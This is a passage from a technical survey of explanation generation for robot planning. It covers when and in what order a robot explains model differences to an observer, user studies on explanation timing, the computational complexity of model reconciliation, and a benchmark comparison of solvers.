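The Fetch example shows what can go wrong without the rule. The compiled problem checks the observer's beliefs one step at a time, so an edit has no effect on steps the robot has already taken. Suppose Fetch picks up the block, tucks, moves, and only then explains that moving requires a lowered torso. This plan costs 4, the same as the best plan in the edited mental model, which uses a crouch instead of a tuck. A goal test that compares only costs will therefore accept it. But the observer doesn't know that tucking lowers the torso, so they think Fetch has done something impossible. If the torso rule has to be explained before the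 move, the planner can't use the move until the observer believes the torso is lowered.

The rule also leaves the planner with fewer possibilities to search. If Fetch explains both the torso rule and the tuck effect, there are 30 ways to fit the two explanations into a plan with four actions. Only eight put the torso rule before the move and the tuck effect before the tuck. If both explanations have to come at the start, as in the tests of the compilation, only two remain.

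However, the rule doesn't cover edits about the situation. The rescue robot never uses the blocked corridor, so it can't explain the blockage just before first using it. A sensible time would be just before the robot leaves the route the commander expects. In the plan that goes through the door, the first move is to P7, which is also on the expected route, so the robot could explain the blockage there. In the published plan, the robot explains it before setting off, at the same cost.

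### What an open door reveals

An epistemic side effect is a change in what the observer believes that comes from watching the robot do its task. It can save an explanation, as it does when the rescue robot opens the door. Opening the door has a conditional effect, which is an effect that occurs only if some fact is true. If the door is unlocked, it opens. The compiled version adds two beliefs:

if unlocked, then open, B(open) and B(unlocked)

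This works because anyone can try to open a locked door. If "unlocked" were an ordinary precondition, the compiled action would require the commander to believe beforehand that the door was unlocked, so the robot would have to tell them.

Going through the door saves no explanations if the commander is reading a proposed plan, because the commander still thinks the door is locked. The robot's best route is then the better choice, since it needs no more explanations than the route through the door. Before the planner chooses a route, the designer therefore has to decide whether the commander will read the plan to approve it or watch the robot carry it out.

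Even a commander who is watching may be confused for a while, because the robot has to drive up to a door the commander thinks is locked. The planner's objective does not account for this confusion.

Watching can also correct beliefs about what an action does. An observer who sees Fetch's torso drop during the tuck learns that tucking lowers it. If the robot has already explained the arm rule, the observer now has both edits of an MME, although the robot had to communicate only one.

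These savings depend on knowing what the observer can see and what they will infer from it. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the planner can predict exactly what the observer sees. They suggest limiting the door rule to facts that no earlier step has used, so that the observer needn't reason back through the whole plan. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues add that an observer who sees an effect still can't be sure what the action does if they suspect that the effect depends on another condition.

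### Splitting an explanation across the plan

The compilation tests for optimality once, at the goal, with all the edits in place, so a robot could drive all the way to the tunnel before explaining why and still pass. *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) requires the steps to make sense as they happen. Its method divides an explanation into parts and gives each part just before the step that needs it. The method takes one of the robot's optimal plans as given, so it doesn't weigh explanation against plan cost.

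Suppose the robot takes the tunnel across the site and then enters a warehouse, where it uses a ramp because the lift is broken. The observer expects it to use the bridge and the lift. If the robot explains everything before it sets off, it has to give three edits at once. It can instead correct the observer about the tunnel and the bridge before it sets off, and mention the lift when it reaches the warehouse.

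Zakershahrak and colleagues define three criteria for a valid split:

- **Plan prefix.** At every step, the plan the observer expects must match the robot's plan from the beginning up to that point.
- **Next action.** Only the coming action has to match. This suits observers who are too busy to look back.
- **Any prefix.** The observer may have several optimal plans in mind, and only one of them has to begin as the robot's plan does.

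For the first criterion, let π be the robot's plan and π′ the plan the observer expects after the first k − 1 parts of the explanation. If part k comes just before step t, then π and π′ must have the same first t − 1 steps.

The difficulty is that a later part can undermine an earlier one, just as the torso rule can make Fetch's plan look impossible to someone who has heard only the arm rule. The exact algorithm prevents this by searching backwards from the robot model, much like the search for an MME:

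1. Find the first step at which the observer's expected plan differs from the robot's.
2. Find the largest set of edits the robot can withhold while the two plans still agree up to and including that step, whichever of the withheld edits the observer learns later.
3. Give all the other edits just before that step.
4. Update the mental model and repeat until the two plans match completely.

This is slow, so the paper uses an approximation that searches forwards from the current mental model for the smallest set of edits that makes the next stretch of the plan match the person's expectations. If a later part of the explanation breaks the match for an earlier step, the search backtracks. The robot therefore has to work out the whole explanation before it starts acting, even though it delivers the parts along the way.

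To check the any-prefix criterion without listing every optimal plan, the planner solves two problems in the edited mental model. It finds the lowest-cost plan and the lowest-cost plan that begins with the robot's steps. If the costs are equal, the observer could have expected those steps. In the second problem, each of the robot's steps adds a marker fact that the next step requires. These markers alone don't force the planner to begin with the robot's steps, so the goal and every other action should also require the last marker.

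Zakershahrak and colleagues compared the three versions with MCEs on five Rover and five Barman problems.

| Method | Edits over all ten problems | Average edits per part | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan prefix | 50 | 1.0–1.7 | 39 |
| Next action | 63 | 1.0–1.4 | 55 |
| Any prefix | 31 | 1.0–1.5 | 20 |
| MCE, all at once | 48 | – | 134 |

The parts were small, usually one or two edits. But the any-prefix total was shorter than the MCEs, which should not be possible if the MCEs were minimal. The any-prefix method stops only when the robot's plan is optimal in the edited mental model, so its parts add up to a complete explanation, which can't be shorter than an MCE. The baseline probably compared the robot's plan with just one optimal plan per model, so its explanations were longer than necessary.

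### Overload at the start or confusion along the way

The same researchers then tested the methods on people recruited online. Participants supervised a simulated Mars rover and marked each of its 30 actions as questionable or not, while also working on three spatial puzzles. Their introduction to the task did not mention that the rover had limited storage and memory and had to calibrate its camera on each target, so some sensible actions looked odd. Two of the 30 actions were random, and participants should have questioned them.

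Each participant saw one of five kinds of explanation: one of the three online methods, an MCE given at the start, or an MCE split at random and spread evenly through the plan. Of the 150 participants, the analysis included only the 94 who spotted both random actions.

| Explanation | Edits | Participants | Accuracy | Actions questioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCE, split at random | 5 | 19 | 74.6% | 8.8 |
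| MCE, all at the start | 5 | 19 | 80.4% | 7.3 |
| Plan prefix | 6 | 20 | 85.8% | 5.3 |
| Next action | 5 | 18 | 85.2% | 5.3 |
| Any prefix | 3 | 18 | 87.2% | 4.9 |

The online methods did better than the MCEs on both measures (p < 0.001). Participants also reported a lower workload with the online methods on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire that covers mental demand, effort and frustration. The three online methods did not differ significantly from one another.

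Splitting the explanation at random was worse than giving it all at the start, both for accuracy (p = 0.043) and for the number of actions questioned (p = 0.028). Smaller portions don't help if they come at the wrong time, probably because people have already questioned a step by the time they hear the reason for it.

The any-prefix result is weak evidence about timing, since those participants had only three edits to take in. The plan-prefix result is stronger, because that group heard one more edit than the MCE groups and still did better. There is no sign that any method, including online explanations, made supervisors less alert or critical, since the analysis excluded a similar number of people from each group (10 to 12) for missing a random action.

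### Putting the edits in order

The order in which a robot explains things can matter even when it explains everything before it starts. *Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone who wants to go shopping. A friend tells her that the car is ready, then that the rain will stop, and finally that the shops are closed. The last fact makes her drop a plan that the first two had encouraged.

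The robot in the three-route example can explain the tunnel in two orders.

| Order | Plan the observer expects after each edit | What they think it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel first | Bridge, bridge, tunnel | 6, 6, 8 |
| Bridge first | Bridge, road, tunnel | 6, 12, 8 |

If the robot starts with the tunnel, the observer changes their mind once, and the expected cost moves by 2 in total. If it starts with the bridge, they change their mind twice, and the expected cost moves by 10.

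A progressive explanation is a complete explanation whose edits are ordered to take the least total effort to follow. If M₀ is the person's initial mental model and Mᵢ is the model after i edits, the planner minimizes the sum of ρ(Mᵢ, Mᵢ₊₁), where ρ is the effort of understanding one edit. This effort is modeled as a weighted sum of features. Some features are specific to the task, and others measure how much the expected plan changes, based on its actions, its cost or the number of changes needed to turn one plan into the next.

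The method learns the weights from the orders in which people explain things. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. It treats each mental model as a state and each edit as an action, and chooses the weights that make people's orders as probable as possible. The sign of ρ needs care in an implementation, because the definition minimizes ρ as an effort, while the published learning and search formulas maximize it as a reward.

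In the first study, participants explained changes in an earthquake-damaged office to someone trapped inside, one change at a time. The method learned from 66 responses and matched 23 (85%) of another 27. Changes to the expected plan mattered a lot, but so did features of the building, and people may mention a fire first regardless of how it affects the plan.

The second study therefore used a damaged nuclear plant where the changes were all alike, each making a marked location dangerous. The two features that compare the plans' actions received weights of 0.44 and 0.46, while the change in cost received only 0.04. This fits the researchers' view that people replan after each fact they hear rather than at the end of the explanation, although the weights alone don't prove it.

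New participants then had four minutes to find a safe route after hearing the dangers in one of three orders.

| Order | Found the correct plan | Workload score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 26 of 27 (96.3%) | 41.9 |
| Random | 41 of 48 (85.4%) | 52.5 |
| By distance from the start | 8 of 12 (66.7%) | 58.4 |

The learned order led to a significantly lower workload. The evidence on accuracy is weaker, because one error in 27 against seven in 48 could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.25). The groups are also very uneven, and only 87 of the 163 people recruited remained after the researchers removed slow and careless responses. They don't report how many people started in each group, so the filter may have affected some orders more than others.

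### When people want to hear it

Early explanations are not always welcome. In Stange and Kopp's *Explaining Before or After Acting?* (2021), a social robot explained an undesirable action either before or after performing it. People who heard the explanation first were less uncertain about what would happen next, but they found the behaviour less desirable, felt less in control and trusted the robot less. In *Reactive or Proactive?*, by contrast, people trusted a robot more, and found its explanations more timely, if it predicted a failure and explained it in advance. One plausible reason is that a warning about a failure gives people a chance to help, while an announcement of something they dislike may leave them feeling powerless.

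People may not need an explanation unless something surprises them. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) surveyed 33 people about a kitchen robot that did unexpected things, such as opening the dishwasher before fetching the cups. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. The paper's robot keeps a list of the actions a user expects to follow each action. If the next action isn't on the list, the robot explains it before performing it and adds it to the list. This is much simpler than a full mental model, but if the list starts empty, the robot explains every action the first time.

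*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) compared two policies for announcing events to 41 passengers in a simulated self-driving car. Under one policy, the car announced every event immediately. Under the other, it spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or said nothing, depending on the event and on what the passenger was doing. The selective policy reduced ratings of interruption from 3.7 to 2.1 on a seven-point scale, and average trust didn't change.

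Delaying messages worked well when they were not urgent. Passengers watching a video on their phones found a message about a blocked drop-off point more appropriate when it was delayed by 20 seconds, and rated it about as useful as without the delay.

Silence had a larger drawback. When the car stopped for a pedestrian the passenger could see, saying nothing reduced interruption from 3.7 to 1.5 but also reduced usefulness from 4.7 to 2.4. Some passengers liked not hearing the obvious, while others wanted evidence that the car had noticed the pedestrian. This is a problem for planners that rely on epistemic side effects, because an observer can see an event without knowing whether the robot has seen it too. Passengers who already trusted automated vehicles were much happier with silence.

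An explanation given just before an action must also leave people time to react. In a game that Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues ran with 17 people (*Timing Matters*, 2025), players took an average of 2.58 seconds to act on a brief cue about which colour of coin to collect. People would presumably take longer to act on a correction to their map of a building.

If a robot didn't explain itself earlier, explaining afterwards can still help. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), Webb, Huang and colleagues studied a simulated high-stakes mission in which a robot broke its user's trust. Trust dropped whether or not the robot explained itself. By the end of the mission, trust had recovered to 7.89 among people who received an explanation, close to its level before the drop, but to only 6.21 among those who didn't.

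## How hard the problem is in the worst case

Every search described so far slows down sharply when the models differ in many places. A better algorithm might fix that, or the problem might be hard for any algorithm. Complexity theory helps to tell which is true by classifying problems by how the work grows with input size in the worst case. It deals with yes-or-no questions, so "find the shortest explanation" becomes "is there an explanation with k edits?"

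### Four kinds of question

A problem is in the class P if an algorithm can answer it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Planning with explanations also involves four larger classes:

- **NP** contains questions of the form "is there a candidate that works?", where checking a candidate is quick. An example is whether a task has a plan with at most 15 steps. Anyone who is handed such a plan can check it by running through it.
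- **coNP** contains questions of the form "does every candidate fail?" An example is whether a 15-step plan is optimal, which is true if every shorter sequence of actions fails. One working counterexample settles the matter.
- **Σ₂ᵖ** (read "sigma two p") combines the two: "is there a choice for which every possible reply fails?" It belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of classes in which each level adds another switch between "there is" and "for every". NP and coNP form the first level.
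- **PSPACE** contains everything an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is whether a task has a plan of any length.

Σ₂ᵖ includes both NP and coNP, and PSPACE includes all three. According to *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL* (Sheng and Bercher, 2026), NP, Σ₂ᵖ and PSPACE are widely conjectured to be different. Comparisons in this section of how hard problems in different classes are assume that conjecture.

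A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Researchers usually prove the second part with a reduction, which translates a problem known to be hard into the new one in polynomial time.

| Task | Complexity |
|---|---|
| List every difference between the models | P |
| Make a given plan work with at most k changes to the actions | P or NP-complete, depending on the changes allowed |
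| Verify that a given plan is optimal | coNP-complete |
| Find an explanation with k edits for a given plan | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a plan and true edits such that the plan works in both models | PSPACE-complete |

Listing every difference always works as an explanation, and *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* points out that computing the list takes only linear time. The difficulty lies entirely in finding a shorter explanation.

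Even making a plan look possible can be hard if the explanation must be short. In *Change the World*, Lin and Bercher study a problem in which a user insists that a plan should work, and a system looks for at most k changes to the actions that would make it work. The problem is in P if the system may only remove delete effects and preconditions, but NP-complete if it may also give actions new add effects.

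Their proof can be turned into an example with true edits. A robot has to make a series of inspections, each of which needs a full battery and drains it. Between inspections it does other jobs, some of which recharge the battery, but the observer doesn't know that any of them do. Explaining that one kind of job recharges the battery takes one edit and accounts for every inspection that comes right after a job of that kind. Choosing the fewest kinds of job that account for all the inspections is the set-cover problem, a standard NP-complete problem.

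Lin, Olz and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification, (Bounded) Plan-Optimality Verification* that verifying that a given plan is optimal is coNP-complete. This holds whether the model lists each action separately or uses general descriptions such as "move".

### One explanation against every shorter plan

Finding a minimally complete explanation (MCE) combines both difficulties, since the planner must choose the edits and then rule out every better plan. The 2022 proof in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* assumes that every action costs 1 and that the given plan π is optimal in the robot model. The problem is then to decide whether there is a set of k true edits after which π works in the mental model and every shorter sequence of actions fails.

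To show that this question belongs to Σ₂ᵖ, the proof writes it as a logical formula:

∃X, Z ∀Y: φ₁(X) ∧ ¬φ₂(X, Y) ∧ φ₃(X, Z)

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". X represents the edits, Y represents a rival plan with at most |π| − 1 steps, and Z represents what happens when the robot follows π. The formula φ₁ limits the number of edits. φ₂ is true if the rival plan reaches the goal in the edited mental model, and φ₃ is true if π does. In the Fetch example, the edits can include the arm rule, and then the robot's plan works and every shorter action sequence fails.

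The other half of the proof shows that the problem is at least as hard as every problem in Σ₂ᵖ. It starts from a standard Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem, which is to decide whether the variables X of a logical formula φ can be set so that φ is true for every setting of its remaining variables, Y. The proof then builds two planning models and a plan so that the edits set X, and a rival plan would have to set Y in a way that makes φ false.

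A formula with one variable in each group shows how this works:

φ = (x and y) or (x and not y)

Setting x to true makes φ true for either value of y, so the answer is yes. (The published proof uses three terms in each bracket, but repeating one of them takes care of that.) To make φ false, a rival plan has to pass two checks:

1. x is false or y is false.
2. x is false or y is true.

The two models have the same actions and differ only in the initial state. In the robot model, x is true, but the observer thinks it is false. The observer also thinks the robot holds two passes, when it has none.

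There are two ways to reach the goal. The long way, which is the plan to explain, takes five steps, four filler actions and a final action. The short way is to switch y on if necessary, clear both checks and finish with either pass, which takes three or four steps. The robot has no passes, so the long way is optimal in its own model. The observer believes the robot has them and may therefore see a shorter way.

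The table gives the shortest rival in the mental model when the robot makes at most one edit. The last column does the same for a formula whose answer is no, (x and y) or (not x and not y).

| What the robot tells the observer | (x and y) or (x and not y) | (x and y) or (not x and not y) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 steps | 4 steps |
| x is true | No shorter plan | 3 steps |
| The first pass is missing | 3 steps | 4 steps |
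| The second pass is missing | 3 steps | 4 steps |

With the first formula, an observer who knows x is true sees that one check needs y off and the other needs y on. The robot can't switch y between the checks, because passing either check removes a fact that the switch requires. Otherwise, the robot could pass the first check, switch y on, pass the second and finish in four steps, and the construction would give the wrong answer.

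With the second formula, a rival can always give y the opposite value to x, so no single edit justifies the five-step plan. Two edits do, because the robot can say that both passes are missing. To rule this out, the construction always includes one more pass than there are X variables and sets k to the number of X variables. Since k edits are too few to remove every pass, an explanation can only succeed by choosing suitable values for X.

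For a larger formula with N brackets, there are |Y| + N + 1 filler actions. The long plan takes |Y| + N + 2 steps, and any successful short plan takes at most |Y| + N + 1, so it is always shorter.

### Exactly k edits or at most k

The paper's definition requires exactly k edits, which isn't always equivalent to allowing at most k. Suppose a corridor has a switch at each end, and its light is on when exactly one switch is up. The robot needs light to use the corridor and can't reach the switches. Both switches are up, so the corridor is dark and the robot goes the long way round. The observer thinks both switches are down, so the observer also concludes that the corridor is dark and expects the robot to go the long way.

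The detour makes sense to the observer without any explanation, and it still does after they are corrected about both switches. Correcting them about only one switch makes them think the light is on, so the detour looks wasteful. So there are complete explanations with zero edits and with two, but none with one.

The printed proof is slightly inconsistent on this point. Its formula has k slots, each holding at most one edit, but slots can stay empty and the same edit can fill several, so the formula expresses "at most k" rather than "exactly k". With k = 1, the formula would give yes for the corridor, but the definition gives no. Adding clauses that fill every slot and forbid repeats would fix this without making the formula much longer.

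The hardness proof works for both versions. If the chosen values of X take fewer than k edits, the robot can use up the rest by mentioning missing passes, and at least one pass always remains. Both versions are therefore Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

For an implementer, "at most k" is more convenient. If the answer is yes for one value of k, it is yes for every larger value, so a binary search can find the shortest explanation. With 20 differences, this takes at most five questions. With "exactly k", a no at one value doesn't rule out a yes at a smaller one, so the implementer has to start from zero and work upwards.

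### Why explaining a plan can be easier than finding one

Explaining a plan appears to be easier than finding one, since ordinary planning is PSPACE-complete. This holds even though explaining a plan involves ruling out every better one, because the explainer already has a plan, and its length limits the length of any competing plan.

A task with n facts can need a plan of up to 2ⁿ − 1 steps. For example, moving 20 disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, although the puzzle has a short description. Anyone who wants that plan explained has to include every move in the input. An algorithm can then take millions of steps and still run in polynomial time, and every rival plan is shorter than the input.

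This advantage disappears if the input contains only the number 1,048,575. Lin and colleagues show that verifying optimality is PSPACE-complete when the algorithm receives the plan's length, written as an ordinary number, instead of the plan.

*On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* acknowledges that the comparison with unrestricted planning isn't entirely fair. Finding a plan no longer than the given one is only NP-complete, and by that standard explaining is harder than planning. This comparison is more useful for a robot whose plans have 15 steps, because it never needs the extremely long plans that make planning PSPACE-complete.

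The argument also requires every action to cost 1. If costs vary, a plan that costs less than the given one can have many more steps. Take any planning task with n facts in which every action costs 1, and add an emergency action that reaches the goal in one step at a cost of 2ⁿ. The emergency plan is optimal only if the original task has no solution, because a solvable task has a solution of at most 2ⁿ − 1 steps. Checking that this one-step plan is optimal is therefore as hard as ordinary planning, and so is deciding whether it needs an explanation.

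Actions that cost nothing can cause this problem, because a lower-cost rival can include any number of them. Costs like those in the rescue example, which range from 10 to 50, don't cause it, because a lower-cost rival can have at most five times as many steps as the given plan.

### Choosing the plan and the explanation together

Sreedharan and colleagues prove that finding a valid solution to an expectation-aware planning problem is PSPACE-complete, the same as ordinary planning. Their proof uses the compilation that puts both models into one problem, but a shorter argument also works. A valid solution exists exactly when the robot's task has a plan, because the robot can follow that plan and correct every difference between the models, whereas no explanation can help if the task has no plan.

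The theorem doesn't limit the number of edits or require the plan to be optimal in the edited mental model. The 2022 result covers both requirements, but only for a plan already chosen. Neither result establishes the worst-case complexity of the joint problem that MEGA solves.

The complexity of the joint problem follows from the definitions, though the derivation here is not a published theorem. As a yes-or-no question, the problem is whether a plan and a set of at most k true edits exist such that the robot can carry out the plan, the plan is optimal in the edited mental model, and its cost in the robot model is within a given budget.

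**With no limit on the plan's length, the joint problem is PSPACE-complete.** An algorithm can solve it in polynomial space by trying each set of edits in turn and reusing the same memory. For each set, it computes the cost of the observer's best plan, then searches for a plan of that cost one action at a time. It stores only the current state in each model and the costs so far, not the whole plan, which might have exponentially many steps. The problem is also PSPACE-hard, because when the two models are identical and the budget is large enough, solving it means deciding whether the task has a plan, which is itself PSPACE-complete.

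**The joint problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete when the plan's length is limited**, assuming that every action costs 1 and the limit is polynomial in the size of the models. It is in Σ₂ᵖ because one existential quantifier can cover both the edits and the plan, followed by a universal quantifier over the rival plans.

In the worst case, the joint problem is no easier than explaining a fixed plan, even though the planner is free to choose a plan that is easy to explain. The example with the passes shows why. The robot has no passes, so every plan it can carry out includes the four filler actions and the final action. The observer knows that those five steps reach the goal, so they won't consider any longer plan optimal. The planner can only reorder the filler actions, which doesn't change the explanation needed.

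Using MEGA's weighted score instead of separate limits doesn't change the complexity class. To confirm that a plan's extra cost is at most t, the planner has to rule out every robot plan whose cost is lower by more than t. This is another "for every" condition, so it can be combined with the one about the observer's rivals. In the example with the passes, the extra cost is always zero, so the problem is equally hard for every value of α.

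The nearest published result concerns Stackelberg planning, in which a leader acts first and a follower then looks for the lowest-cost plan that reaches a goal. The leader tries to raise that cost or make the goal unreachable. Behnke and Steinmetz (2024) find the same pair of complexity classes in *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification*.

| Problem | Plans of any length | Plans of polynomial length |
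|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planning | PSPACE | NP |
| Plan and edits, valid in both models | PSPACE | NP† |
| Plan and at most k edits, also optimal in the edited mental model | PSPACE† | Σ₂ᵖ† |
| Stackelberg planning | PSPACE | Σ₂ᵖ |

Every problem in the table is complete for its class. The dagger marks results derived from the definitions.

Behnke and Steinmetz conclude that, unless NP and Σ₂ᵖ are the same, any polynomial-size translation into ordinary planning must sometimes make the plans exponentially longer. Otherwise, a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem would be in NP. The same conclusion applies to balanced plans. The 2020 compilation keeps its plans short by leaving the optimality test outside the compiled problem, and this result suggests that including the test would sometimes make them exponentially longer. Later compilations use richer kinds of planning for that reason.

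### What makes the problem easier

These results describe the hardest inputs of each size, and a building map rarely resembles a construction with passes and filler actions. They still show a designer which simplifications remove a source of difficulty.

Limiting explanations to a small, fixed number of edits makes the problem easier. With 20 differences, only 1,351 of the possible mental models are within three edits of the original. The planner can check the given plan in each one, so only the optimality checks remain hard, and the problem falls from Σ₂ᵖ to coNP. This fits the measured run times, which were much shorter when a few edits were enough.

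The problem also gets easier if the observer names the alternatives they have in mind. Otherwise, with 40 possible actions, a 15-step plan has more than 10²² shorter sequences to rule out. If the explanation only has to address a short list of named alternatives, the planner can check them one by one, and the problem's complexity drops to NP.

Sheng and Bercher find a similar drop in complexity in model repair, where the changes need not be true. The problem is NP-complete if the repaired model has to exclude a list of unwanted plans, but Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it has to exclude every plan up to a certain length that fits a pattern. Their proof of the harder case adapts the 2022 construction.

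Accepting a nearly optimal plan doesn't help in the same way. Lin and colleagues prove that checking whether a plan is within a given number of steps of the optimum is also coNP-complete, since the planner still has to rule out every plan shorter by more than that number. A soft objective has the same drawback if the planner has to measure the remaining surprise exactly.

Simplifying the robot's actions may not be enough either. Behnke and Steinmetz consider tasks in which each action has a single effect and preconditions that only require facts to be true. Deciding whether such a task has a plan is in P, but in Stackelberg planning, deciding whether the leader can block the follower completely is NP-complete. When costs matter, ordinary planning for these tasks is NP-complete and Stackelberg planning is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. These results suggest, but don't prove, that explanation may stay hard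 even with such simple actions.

Sreedharan and Bercher extend the 2022 result to actions with conditional effects and to preconditions that offer alternatives, such as "the door is open or the robot has a key". They sketch a proof that the problem remains Σ₂ᵖ-complete, but write in their related work section that membership in Σ₂ᵖ still has to be established. The theorem looks right, because the original argument only needs a plan to be simulated in polynomial time, and that is still possible with such actions.

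The same reasoning covers minimally monotonic explanations (MMEs), which must remain valid whatever true facts the observer learns later. The planner must consider every set of further edits as well as every rival plan, but two consecutive "for every" conditions can be combined into one. Finding an MME of a given length is therefore still in Σ₂ᵖ, although the published search for MMEs is often much slower than the search for MCEs.

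## Choosing a solver when the plan is already fixed

Sometimes the robot can't choose its plan because a supervisor has already approved one, other machines depend on it, or it comes from a planner that the designer can't change. The robot then only has to find a minimally complete explanation (MCE), which is the shortest explanation that makes the plan optimal in the human's mental model.

Fixing the plan rules out the compromises that MEGA can find, such as taking the road with one correction. If the plan is only partly settled, a designer can recover some of these compromises by listing a few candidate plans, finding the MCE for each and comparing their scores.

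The simplest solver is the blind search over models described earlier, which calls a planner to test each set of edits. A failed test rules out only that set. The three alternatives below are meant either to get more information from each test or to pass the whole problem to another kind of solver. All three assume that every action costs 1, so a plan's cost is the number of actions in it.

### Hitting sets over logical formulas

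Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2021), in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, write each model as a set of logical formulas about which facts and actions are possible at each step. The robot's formulas imply that no plan reaches the goal in fewer steps than the robot's own plan, but the observer's formulas don't imply this. The task is to find the smallest set of the robot's formulas that can be added to the observer's so that the combined set implies it.

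The method uses each failure to narrow the search. Suppose a robot goes the long way round a building because 20 doors are locked, and the observer doesn't know that any of them are. The only two shortcuts go through doors X and Y, and through doors Y and Z.

1. With no edits, the observer sees a shorter plan through X and Y. Every explanation must therefore mention X or Y.
2. The solver tries X alone. The shortcut through Y and Z remains, so every explanation must also mention Y or Z.
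3. The smallest set that meets both requirements is Y alone. It blocks both shortcuts, so it is the MCE.

A hitting set contains at least one member of every group collected so far. Since the solver always tries a smallest hitting set, the first one that works is a shortest explanation. In the example, the solver needs three tests, while blind search could need 21.

Unlike blind search, this method requires the robot's own formulas to rule out every better plan, so it can't explain a compromise such as the road.

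### A leader picks the edits and a follower looks for a shorter plan

Sreedharan and Bercher turn the problem into Stackelberg planning, in which a leader acts first and a follower responds. Their compiled problem contains two copies of the observer's picture of the situation:

1. The leader makes up to k edits. Each edit uses up a token and changes both copies.
2. The leader stops explaining and carries out the robot's plan in one copy.
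3. The follower starts from the edited situation in the other copy and may take at most |π| − 1 steps, one fewer than the robot's plan.

The follower wins if it reaches the goal within that limit, or if the robot's plan breaks down or misses the goal. The leader therefore needs edits that make the plan work and leave the follower with no shorter one.

Fetch's plan has four steps (pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down), so the follower gets three of them. The table shows the leader's options when k is 1. The edits concern actions, but the compilation can rewrite them as facts in the initial state.

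| Leader's edit | Robot's plan | Follower's response | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Works | Pick up, move, put down | Follower |
| Arm rule | Works | No plan with three steps | Leader |
| Torso rule | Breaks down at the move | Reports the failure | Follower |
| Tuck effect | Works | Pick up, move, put down | Follower |

The arm rule is the MCE, as before. The compiled problem allows at most k edits, because the leader can leave tokens unused. A binary search over k then finds the shortest explanation.

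Anyone who builds this from the paper should make two changes. The first is to add the leader's tokens to the initial state, because the printed version omits them and the leader can't make any edits without them. The second is to replace the follower's tokens with a step counter. The follower has a separate token for each step and can use them in any order, so for a 14-step plan its 13 tokens can be in 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations, while a counter would have only 14 values.

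### Planning against every possible outcome

In fully observable nondeterministic (FOND) planning, an action can have several outcomes, and the planner must reach the goal whichever one occurs. Sreedharan and Bercher use this to test rival plans. The planner makes its edits and carries out the robot's plan as the leader does. It then takes |π| − 1 steps, each with one possible outcome for every action in the model. An outcome applies its action's effects, or sets a failure flag if the action's preconditions don't hold. The explanation succeeds only if every sequence of outcomes either sets the flag or misses the goal.

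With five actions and three steps, Fetch has 125 sequences. The number grows very quickly with the size of the model, although many sequences lead to the same state.

The printed version of this compilation needs more repair. Its final check doesn't require the planner to take the nondeterministic steps first, so the planner could run the check immediately and skip the rivals. Those steps also have no outcome in which nothing happens, so a rival that reaches the goal early may be forced into a further step that undoes the goal, and the planner would miss that rival. An implementer should allow the check only after the last nondeterministic step and add a do-nothing outcome.

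FOND planning is harder than Stackelberg planning in the worst case, but researchers have worked on its planners for much longer. Sreedharan and Bercher included both to see whether the more mature software would make up for the harder problem.

Another option is a solver for logical formulas of the form "there is a choice for which every reply fails". *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* suggests running such a solver with increasing explanation lengths, and Sreedharan and Bercher list the idea as future work. For their richer models, the approach depends on the problem belonging to Σ₂ᵖ. Their paper states this as a theorem but also calls it unsettled.

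### The 2026 comparison

Sreedharan and Bercher ran all four methods on the 100 problems mentioned earlier, each with five differences in the initial state and a 30-minute limit. They made five problems from each of 20 tasks, with five tasks per domain. The robot's average plan length ranged from 7.4 steps in Zenotravel, which involves flying passengers between cities, to 14.6 in Rover.

| Domain | Actions | Blind search | Stackelberg | Hitting sets | FOND |
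|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40–84 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 10 |
| Driverlog | 200–574 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 3 |
| Rover | 277–892 | 25 | 25 | 15 | 0 |
| Zenotravel | 3,498–12,512 | 25 | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Total solved | | 100 | 100 | 70 | 18 |

Although FOND planners are mature, FOND planning was the fastest method only on the smallest Zenotravel task, where it narrowly beat the Stackelberg planner.

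Hitting sets were fastest on all five Blocksworld tasks, averaging 1.4 to 3.4 seconds, but failed on the largest Rover and Zenotravel tasks. A likely reason is the size of the formulas, which need a variable for every action at every step. A common way to stop two actions from happening at once is to forbid each pair separately, which with 12,512 actions means about 78 million pairs per step.

Blind search and Stackelberg planning were each faster on ten of the 20 tasks. Stackelberg planning was always faster in Blocksworld, where it took 1.5 to 6.6 seconds and blind search took 9 to 16 seconds. On the two largest Zenotravel tasks, blind search averaged 37 and 50 seconds, while Stackelberg planning averaged about 327.

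But the Stackelberg times varied much less. On one Driverlog task, blind search averaged 50 seconds with a standard deviation of 99, while Stackelberg planning averaged 19 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.15. The steadier method may suit a robot that has to answer by a deadline, even where its average time is worse. With two processor cores, the robot could run both methods and use whichever finishes first.

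### When blind search should stop keeping up

Sreedharan and Bercher attribute the success of blind search to the explanations being short, and the results by domain fit this. Compared with the other two leading methods, blind search did worst in Blocksworld, where explanations were longest, averaging 2.8 to 3.6 edits.

The small number of differences must also have helped, since even the worst case required only 32 planner calls. The next table shows how many models blind search must test before it reaches the first explanation of a given length.

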